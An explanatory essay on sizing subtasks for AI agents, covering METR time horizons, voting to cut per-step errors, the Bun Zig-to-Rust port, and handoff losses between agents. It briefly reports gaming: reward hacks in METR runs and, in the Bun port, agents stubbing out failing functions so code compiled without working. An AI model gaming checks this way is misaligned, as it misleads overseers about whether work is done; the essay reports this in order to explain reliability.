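# How large a task to delegate to an AI agent: subtask size and reliable task horizons

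## What a task horizon measures, and what delegation costs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a terminal, a code editor and a web browser. It issues a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of budget. Engineers and researchers now give agents work that would take a person hours or days. They can give one agent the whole project or divide it into subtasks, each with its own instructions and a check at the end. Smaller subtasks are less likely to fail, but dividing a project into more of them takes more human time to write and check. Choosing a size therefore requires an estimate of how likely an agent is to finish a subtask of a given length, and some idea of how much time a person will spend writing and checking each one.

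The best-known estimate of the first kind is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it, not the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

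METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality testing.

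Agents then attempt the same tasks, six independent runs on each, up to a limit on time and on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Reviewers go through suspicious runs for reward hacks, cases where the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to the results. With *t* for task length and *h* for the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

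$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the predicted chance of success and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. Put *t* equal to *h* and the chance is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β.

The curve's steepness matters for delegation because it determines how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Suppose, for illustration, that β = 1 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours. The 80% horizon is then 3 hours, the 90% horizon 1 hour 20 minutes, and the 99% horizon about 7 minutes. A flatter curve would make these three horizons even shorter. Managers would most like to know the horizons at high reliability, but those have the least data behind them. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

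An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first task suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many of the tasks an agent fails near its horizon, a second run with the same instructions will therefore fail too.

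METR counts work as a single task only if it is a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a long task when each fix brings up a new problem that only makes sense in light of the earlier ones.

### The figures, and how far to trust them

The current public suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from METR's January 2026 release of that suite. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher about how AI progress overtook her forecasts within weeks.

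| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

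From the top row to the bottom, the horizon grew about two-hundredfold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. The estimate of current growth depends on the starting date. METR gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The intervals in the last column widen at the longest horizons, where a delegator would want them narrow. Cotra says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the newest models solve nearly all of it, so few tasks are left to distinguish one strong model from another. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take.

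The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its first suite of 170 tasks to the current suite of 228, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January values in the table are slightly out of date. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

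METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The horizon still mainly measures work whose success a program can verify.

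Some of the figures in circulation for models newer than Mythos Preview are extrapolations. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used an internal Anthropic capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam disputes that estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and reads METR's 80% chart as showing about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. Four hours is the more useful number for deciding what to delegate, although it too describes benchmark tasks, on which agents do better than on the jobs that staff at AI companies give them.

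The logistic fit assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. He also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Difficulty was nearly flat for short tasks, those taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to the straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

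If the same holds for pieces of a larger project, cutting a subtask from five hours to thirty minutes should improve an agent's odds a lot, and cutting it further to five minutes should hardly improve them. But each task in METR's suite was written to stand alone, so the pattern may not hold for a thirty-minute part of a project.

### A forty-hour project

Suppose a skilled machine learning researcher has a 40-hour project to add a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, to an existing training codebase. Writing the optimiser and connecting it to the code takes 8 hours, and testing it on small models takes another 8. The ablations, repeated experiments that each remove or change one component to see how much it contributes, take 16 hours, and the write-up takes the last 8. These are hours of human work and exclude the time the machines spend training.

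The horizon figures are too imprecise to show whether an agent could do the whole 40-hour task in one go. With β = 1 again, the formula above gives a 23% chance of success for a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Across Opus 4.6's interval, the chance runs from 12% for a horizon of 5.3 hours to 62% for one of 66 hours, a range wide enough to change how one would plan the week.

The project also isn't a single 40-hour task in METR's sense, because the ablation runs are largely independent of each other. Their 16 hours might amount to sixteen one-hour tasks. Getting the optimiser to work inside an unfamiliar codebase is closer to the debugging case, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

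Dividing the project into steps introduces error compounding, meaning that the project's chance of success falls as more steps must all go right. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 80% a step, which is roughly what an agent with a 4-hour 80% horizon would achieve on 4-hour pieces, it drops to 11%. For the whole project to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step.

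Smaller steps don't by themselves raise the project's chance of success. If the failure rate per hour (the chance of a fatal error per hour of task length, given none so far) were the same throughout a task, twenty 2-hour steps would each succeed about 95% of the time, and the project would still succeed only 35% of the time. Checking the work between steps can raise that figure. If a check caught every failure and the agent got one more attempt with the same odds, each 90% step would succeed 99% of the time, and the ten-step project about 90% of the time. Both assumptions are optimistic, because checks miss some failures and METR's results for GPT-5 show that an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it on every run.

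### What each subtask costs

METR's task horizons don't include the time it takes to write instructions, because its tasks arrive fully specified. Before an agent can run the ablations, the researcher has to say which components to remove, which configuration is the baseline, how many times to repeat each run with a different random seed, and where to save the results. Much of that work is the same whether the subtask covers two ablations or sixteen. That part, together with starting the check and merging the result, makes up the fixed human time that each subtask takes whatever its size.

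Suppose each subtask has a fixed overhead of 15 minutes. Splitting the 40-hour project into four ten-hour subtasks then takes one hour of overhead, and splitting it into forty one-hour subtasks takes ten. With 240 ten-minute subtasks, the overhead is 60 hours, 50% more than the researcher would need to do the project herself.

The cost of running the agent is no longer trivial either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. These are list prices, presumably well above what the computing costs OpenAI. Still, $2,400 over an eight-hour day is $300 an hour, which is enough to matter when comparing one long run with several short ones.

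Delegated work also has to be checked. Part of the review grows with the length of the subtask, because a day's worth of code takes longer to read than an hour's worth. That part is the checking cost per hour. An agent's output tends to look finished, which makes it tempting to skimp on checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, an article on the same OpenAI figures, notes that agents frequently need close supervision, since work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. The value of a check depends on its catch rate, the share of failed subtasks that it detects.

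Redoing failed work takes another run of the agent, plus the researcher's time to find out what went wrong and, if the agent would otherwise fail the same way again, to rewrite the instructions. Much more work is lost when the failure is discovered late. For example, an optimiser with a subtle bug in how it scales its updates may still train a small model well. If nobody notices the bug until the write-up, the 16 hours of ablations that used the optimiser are worthless too.

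Merging is the last kind of overhead and the easiest to forget. Two agents working in parallel may edit the same configuration file or make different assumptions about how results are stored, and somebody has to reconcile them. Splitting up sequential work raises a different problem, handoff loss, which is the drop in reliability when an agent starts from a summary of earlier work instead of the full record. For example, if the agent writing the report gets only a summary of ablations that another agent ran, it may not know that two runs crashed and were restarted with other settings.

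People who build and use agents weigh these costs differently and hold three views on subtask size. Some would split a project into the smallest steps that can be checked, because a failure caught after ten minutes wastes only ten minutes of work. Others would give the whole project to a single agent, because every split loses information that later steps need. A third group would calculate the subtask length that minimizes the total cost of instructions, runs, checks, repairs and merging.

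## The case for the smallest checkable steps

Smaller steps help only if somebody checks them, and the main argument for very small steps is that they are easier to check. A short answer is easy to test or compare with another answer. A model with a few hundred words in view is also less likely to get confused than one with the record of a thousand earlier steps. If the checks are good enough, a project's reliability no longer depends on how long an agent can work unaided, because the delegator can increase reliability by adding checks.

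The best evidence for this view is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025), which used a small language model to complete more than a million dependent steps without a mistake.

### One agent per move

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so six disks need 63 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple had earlier asked leading reasoning models to write out whole solutions in one go. The models did well up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

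Meyerson's team, from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gave every move to a separate agent. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy. The agent should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The agent replied with its move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next agent's prompt.

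The team first tested several models on a random sample of steps. Error rates per step barely changed as the number of disks grew, and small models did about as well as more expensive reasoning models. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which they estimated would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models.

At each step the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and drew another. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one of the long answers, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on disk 2. It concluded that three moves were legal where the strategy allows only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached its 2,048-token limit.

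All 1,048,575 moves were correct. The run took at least three model calls per move, or about 3.1 million in total. The shortest first-round answer was 256 tokens, so the output came to roughly 800 million tokens or more. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, because few moves needed a fourth.

### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all wrong answers are identical. Identical wrong answers are the worst case because their votes all count toward the same answer. The right answer's lead starts at zero, rises by one with each right vote and falls by one with each wrong vote. Voting stops when the lead reaches *k* or −*k*.

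Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains *j* wrong votes, it must contain *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*j*+*k*) × (1−*p*)^*j*. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*j* × (1−*p*)^(*j*+*k*). The first sequence is (*p*/(1−*p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever the value of *j*. Every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, so the right answer is also (*p*/(1−*p*))^*k* times as likely to win overall. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

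$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

Meyerson and colleagues take this result from the gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability. At *p* = 0.99 the ratio *p*/(1−*p*) is 99, so raising *k* by one makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. For a task of exactly one million steps, the formula gives these figures:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that all million steps are right | Average votes per step |
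|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | effectively zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

If the model gets 99% of steps right and each decision needs a lead of three votes, a million-step task will have about one wrong decision on average and a 36% chance of having none. A lead of four takes one more vote per step, about a third more, and raises the chance of no wrong decisions to 99%. A lead of three was enough in the actual run because gpt-4.1-mini was more than 99% accurate. By the formula, a lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect run if the model gets fewer than about 1 step in 275 wrong.

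The same arithmetic explains why the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. A task of *s* steps needs the chance of error at each step to be well below 1/*s*. Each extra vote of lead divides that chance by a constant, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of *s*, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to *s*·ln *s*. At 99% accuracy per step, a lead of six votes would give a billion-step task a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

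### What larger units would cost

Voting gets expensive when each agent handles many steps, because two answers count as the same vote only if they agree on every step. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* gets *m* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*m*. As *m* grows, most samples contain a mistake somewhere, and the mistakes fall in different places, so few answers match. If producing one step costs *c*, Meyerson and colleagues put the expected cost of the whole task at about

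$$\frac{c \, s \, k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per unit because of the factor *p*^(*m*−1) in the denominator. At 99% per-step accuracy and the same *k*, 100-step units cost 2.7 times as much as single steps, 500-step units about 150 times as much, and 1,000-step units about 23,000 times as much.

Ten-step units, however, cost only about 9% more than single steps. The cost rises steeply once a unit is longer than the number of steps an agent usually completes without an error, about a hundred at 99% per-step accuracy. The formula therefore gives strong reason to avoid very long units but little reason to prefer one step to ten.

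It also leaves out any fixed overhead per unit, since it counts only the price of the tokens the model generates. That was reasonable for the Hanoi run, in which a program wrote every prompt and counted every vote. If a person had spent 15 minutes on each of the roughly one million units, the overhead would have been about 260,000 hours. Units this small are practical only when software writes the instructions and runs the checks.

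### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A software project from May 2026 shows how far that kind of automation can go outside a puzzle. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. He had written most of it in the programming language Zig, and it had recurring memory bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such bugs before the program runs. The move took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so this is a company's account of its own product.

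Before any agent wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours with the model writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded the results in a shared file. He tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. After that, the unit of work changed with each stage.

| Stage | Unit of work | Check |
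|---|---|---|
| Translating the code | one Zig file | two reviewing agents, who compared it with the original and the guide |
| Getting it to compile | the errors in one crate (a package that Rust compiles as a unit), about 16,000 errors in all | the compiler and two reviewing agents |
| Getting it to run | the crashes from one Bun command | running the command, and two reviewing agents |
| Passing the tests | one failing test file | the test suite and two reviewing agents |

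At every stage, one agent did the work, two others reviewed it, and then an agent applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, saw the changes but none of the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but freed memory that another library was still using.

The strongest check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system it makes nearly 1.4 million assertions, and Sumner says the team skipped or deleted none of the tests. He merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or about $114 per original file. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The developer Simon Willison (2026) later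 found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which confirms that the new version is in ordinary use.

The port supports using small units, though its units were much larger than a single Hanoi move. A Zig file averaged about 370 lines, and at first no translated file could run by itself. The unit changed with the available checks. It was a file while the only check was to compare the new code with the old, a crate once the compiler could run, and a test file once the program worked. Sumner also had almost no overhead per unit, because one guide served 1,448 files and a program handed out the work. He didn't compare different unit sizes, so the port can't show that single files were a better choice than groups of ten.

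When agents had to get the crates to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but those functions didn't work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, where something that worked in the Zig version broke in the Rust one. Several came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. Zig always runs code inside an assertion, but Rust removes code inside a debug assertion from the released program. One such line updated a record that Bun needed when reloading web pages, so reloading broke only in the released version. More reviewers of the same kind might not have helped, because they would have had little to notice when comparing lines that look the same.

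The division into stages caused another regression. An agent had set a size limit to a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would set the real value. No later phase did, and large projects hit the limit.

### Where the argument depends on the task

The million-step result depends on features of the puzzle that many projects lack. The first is that the steps were known in advance. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real workflows have irregular boundaries that somebody has to discover, and that the method gets its reliability from brute-force repeated sampling. They propose a system that learns where to divide a task, but they also tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. Bun's port had an equivalent of known steps, because the old Zig code specified what every new file should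 do. The researcher adding an optimiser to a training codebase has no such specification, and much of her work is finding out what the steps are.

Hanoi moves also have exactly one right answer under the given strategy. Voting counts identical answers, but two correct implementations of an optimiser will almost never be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judge would make mistakes of its own. The choice of which components to test in the ablations may have several reasonable answers, so the votes may not converge on one.

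The next agent needs to know only the positions of the disks and the previous move. In most work, a short summary omits some of what earlier steps produced, so information is also lost in handoffs.

The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. It also requires *p* to be above one half at every step, because below that, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If one confusing step has *p* = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. A single step like this is enough to spoil a million-step task.

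Meyerson and colleagues came close to this problem. When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both runs. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, especially when the system repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Both wrong answers competing in that vote came from the same mistake, taking the largest disk on a peg to be the top one, and both moved disk 13. They recorded the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers. If they had matched, the system would have combined their votes, making it harder for the right answer to win.

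*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) quantifies this limit with a model in which repeated sampling lowers the error rate only to a floor set by the failures that the samples share. In the simplest example, the floor is the error rate of a single answer multiplied by the correlation between answers. With a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, one step in 1,000 goes wrong however many votes the system collects, and a thousand-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. The Hanoi run could succeed only because its shared failures were far rarer than that. To keep shared failures rare on harder tasks, Meyerson's team suggests rewording the prompt between samples or using different models.

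The paper responds to the objection about known steps by explaining that it leaves planning out on purpose, to test whether models can carry out a clear plan separately from whether they can devise one. It describes finding a good decomposition as a separate open problem. The lab's own summary, Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), names planning as the next step.

Meyerson and colleagues have made a small start on having agents divide the work themselves, using multiplication. Agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and voted on which split to use. They repeated this to a fixed depth, then voted on the answers as they combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above what a single agent managed. Multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways to break it up,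 so this test is much easier than dividing a software project. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into steps this small, or can be only at a prohibitive cost.

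## The case for keeping work with one agent

The main argument for giving one agent the whole job is that handoffs lose information. If one agent finishes the new optimiser and another starts on the ablations from its notes, the second may not know that the first tried another way of scaling the updates and dropped it because the small model stopped learning. If the notes omit a detail like this, later agents can't recover it from them.

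### Why a summary can't beat the full record

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the argument in terms of information theory. Call the correct answer *Y*, the full record *C*, and the messages that one agent writes for another *M*. The first agent writes *M* from *C* alone, so *M* can't contain anything about *Y* that isn't already in *C*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, expresses this as

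$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

An agent that has the full record could write the summary it would have handed to a second agent, ignore everything else, and do exactly what the second agent would have done, succeeding just as often. The best use of the full record is therefore at least as good as the best use of a summary, however good the summary is.

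Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a version for networks of agents, such as planners, workers and reviewers that call tools and send each other messages. The network's average penalty for mistakes can't be lower than that of one ideal decision maker who sees the original request and every tool result, whatever the penalty for each kind of mistake. This is because the agents' messages only rearrange information that entered from outside the network.

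The same paper calculates the loss from a handoff. Suppose the final agent gives a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right one. Handing over a summary instead of the full record then increases the penalty by exactly the information about the answer that the record contains and the summary lacks. For example, the full record of an ablation might show whether a crashed run restarted with the old learning rate or a new one. If a reader of the summary can only consider the two equally likely, the handoff has lost one bit. These losses add up along a chain of agents, and none of them can be negative. A short summary loses nothing if its reader ends up with the same probabilities as a reader of the full record.

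An extra agent that only rereads the same transcript can't raise the best achievable accuracy, but a test can, because its result is new information. When Ao and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini questions about an invented knowledge base, it got 24.3% right without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one.

They also tested handoffs on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A single gpt-4.1-mini agent answered 90.7% correctly. A relay of two agents scored 41.2%, a relay of three 43.5%, and a relay of five 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Ordinary handoffs are unlikely to reduce accuracy this much, and the format of the messages explains much of the drop. When three agents passed on their probabilities for the answers, they scored 75.2%, which is still more than 15 points below the single agent on questions that didn't need to be split.

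### What the audits found

The theorems describe the best that an ideal reasoner could do with the information. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents behave the same way, and these are easy to get wrong because several agents usually use more computation than the single agent they are compared with.

Tran and Kiela therefore gave the single agent and the multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. They tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models on questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy for one agent and three of their five multi-agent designs.

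| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of agents, one step each | Parallel subtasks | Two agents debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reasoned, so the top row has little bearing on real work. With more tokens, the single agent scored about four points higher than the chain. The debaters, which each got the whole question, nearly matched the single agent at 10,000 tokens, while the two designs that divided the question stayed behind. This fits the view that the loss comes from dividing the question, though four points is modest.

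The mistakes were also of the expected kind. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the chain got wrong, and the chain correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent and tended to drift from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the chain had the right answer in its reasoning but lost it before giving its final answer.

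Adding agents can do far more harm on longer tasks whose steps must be done in order. According to Anchan and Sen's summary of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), adding agents helped on some kinds of tasks but lowered performance by up to 70% on sequential planning. Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict when extra agents would help, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to. Tran and Kiela read the same study as showing that the benefits came mostly with weaker models and harder tasks, and shrank or reversed as models improved.

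In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents with a baseline that asks one model the same question five times and takes the majority answer. They ran four models on hard science and mathematics questions, software repairs and web research. The baseline generally won, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was a set of very difficult mathematics problems, on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better with the frameworks. A single GPT-5 agent with voting also beat the most elaborate teams built from the older GPT-4o, using less than half the tokens.

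In many of the automatically designed teams, the agents had different job titles but did much the same work. Some teams were in effect an expensive way of asking the same question several times. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against these automatic designers than against dividing work among agents. It is not evidence against voting, since the winning baseline used it.

To test whether a good split could help, the same team built a task that is easy to divide. Each of its 588 test problems contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' purchases and sales. The model has to find the dates on which each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, then name the investor who got there first or last. The work can be divided by investor because the calculations for one don't depend on those for another.

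The researchers then designed a split by hand. One agent turned the problem into a structured list, and for each investor another agent pulled out the relevant prices and a third did the calculations. An ordinary Python program started the agents and made the final comparison. Anchan and Sen report that GPT-5 scored 57.0 with the voting baseline and 96.5 with the expert's split, which cost about 16% more ($554.82 against $478.40). The automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost.

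GPT-5 improved so much partly because each agent saw only one investor's data, and perhaps partly because a program took over the coordination and the final step. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Weaker models gained less: GPT-OSS-120B went from 26.1 to 36.1, and GPT-4o from 22.1 to 22.6. Splitting up the data won't help a model that can't do the calculations even on a small part of it. The figures also leave out the expert's time, though one design served all 588 problems.

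### Agents don't use everything they have

GPT-5 got over 40% of the problems wrong even when given the full price tables, which contained all the information the theorems require. The theorems compare the best possible use of the full record with the best possible use of a summary. Tran and Kiela state this assumption explicitly and call it perfect context utilization. If a model becomes less reliable as its context fills up, a fresh agent with a good summary can do better than an agent with the full record in its context.

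The researchers tested the assumption by corrupting the text given to a small Qwen model. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent outperformed the chain of agents, but at 70% the chain was clearly ahead. Masking tokens gave the same reversal. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, however, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Random corruption is also a poor stand-in for a long working session, where the text is mostly accurate but there is too much of it.

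Other researchers have measured context degradation, the fall in reliability as a model's context gets longer. Anchan and Sen review several such studies. In one, by Modarressi and colleagues, eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with short texts. In another, Hong and colleagues tested eighteen commercial models and found a decline that varied by task and model. Du and colleagues found that accuracy falls with length even when the model has located the right passage.

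The size of the effect depends a good deal on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got about 5% of the sums wrong at every length. The instructions at the top also asked for the answer on a line in a fixed format. The model always included that line when there was no extra text, but left it out of 25.5% of its replies at the greatest length. Most of these replies still gave the right number, but a program that reads the agent's output would count them all as failures.

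Failed runs show the same weakness. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Only 11 of the 95 mistakes started in messages, delegation or other coordination between agents. The study has no single-agent runs for comparison and relies on a model's judgement, but it suggests that runs fail more often because agents ignore evidence than because they lack it.

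### When to hand over to a fresh agent

Anchan and Sen combine the two effects in one model. They treat a task as a chain of *L* steps that must all succeed. A single agent adds *k* tokens to its context at every step, and each token raises the failure rate of later steps by λ. Handing over to a fresh agent resets the context to a summary of *s* tokens but incurs a handoff loss *h*.

Failure is measured as the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success, because these values can be added across steps. Small values are close to the chance of failure, so a handoff with *h* = 0.02 does about as much harm as a 2% chance of failure. *h* counts only the harm from what the summary omits, not the benefit of the shorter context.

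Take the extreme case first, with a fresh agent for every step. By step *t*, the single agent carries *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* more tokens than a fresh agent would. Averaged over every step after the first, the excess is *kL*/2 − *s* tokens, and each one costs λ. A handoff at each of those steps costs *h*. Fresh agents therefore come out ahead when λ(*kL*/2 − *s*) is larger than *h*, or

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

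The paper's example is an agent reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, λ is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02. The formula gives 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so one agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a relay of single-step agents does better on longer ones.

One step per agent is rarely the best choice, though. An agent that handles *m* steps carries about *km*/2 tokens of its own work on average, which adds λ*km*/2 to the failure rate of each step. It also spreads the cost of one handoff over *m* steps, or *h*/*m* each. On a long task the total is smallest when these two costs are equal, which happens at

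$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

For the ledger this is the square root of 0.04/0.002, or about 4.5 transactions per agent. The next table applies the model to a ledger of 100 transactions. These parameters are plausible assumptions and don't come from measurements.

| Transactions per agent | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 16.2% |
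| 10 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% |
| 100 (one agent) | 0.002% |

A rough estimate of the best size is good enough here, because being off by a factor of two in either direction lowers the success rate by about four percentage points. The crossover is also less sharp than the figure of 22 suggests, because that figure assumes single-step agents. With four transactions per agent and the same parameters, two agents start to beat one at eight transactions, but only by 88.5% to 88.0%. Even the best split fails five times in six on 100 transactions, because nobody checks the work along the way.

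If λ is zero, a handoff brings some loss and no benefit, so one agent is at least as good at any length. Theorems by Tran and Kiela and by Ao and colleagues imply the same for a reasoner whose accuracy doesn't depend on how much it has read. At the other extreme, the million-step puzzle had almost no handoff loss, which made tiny steps practical.

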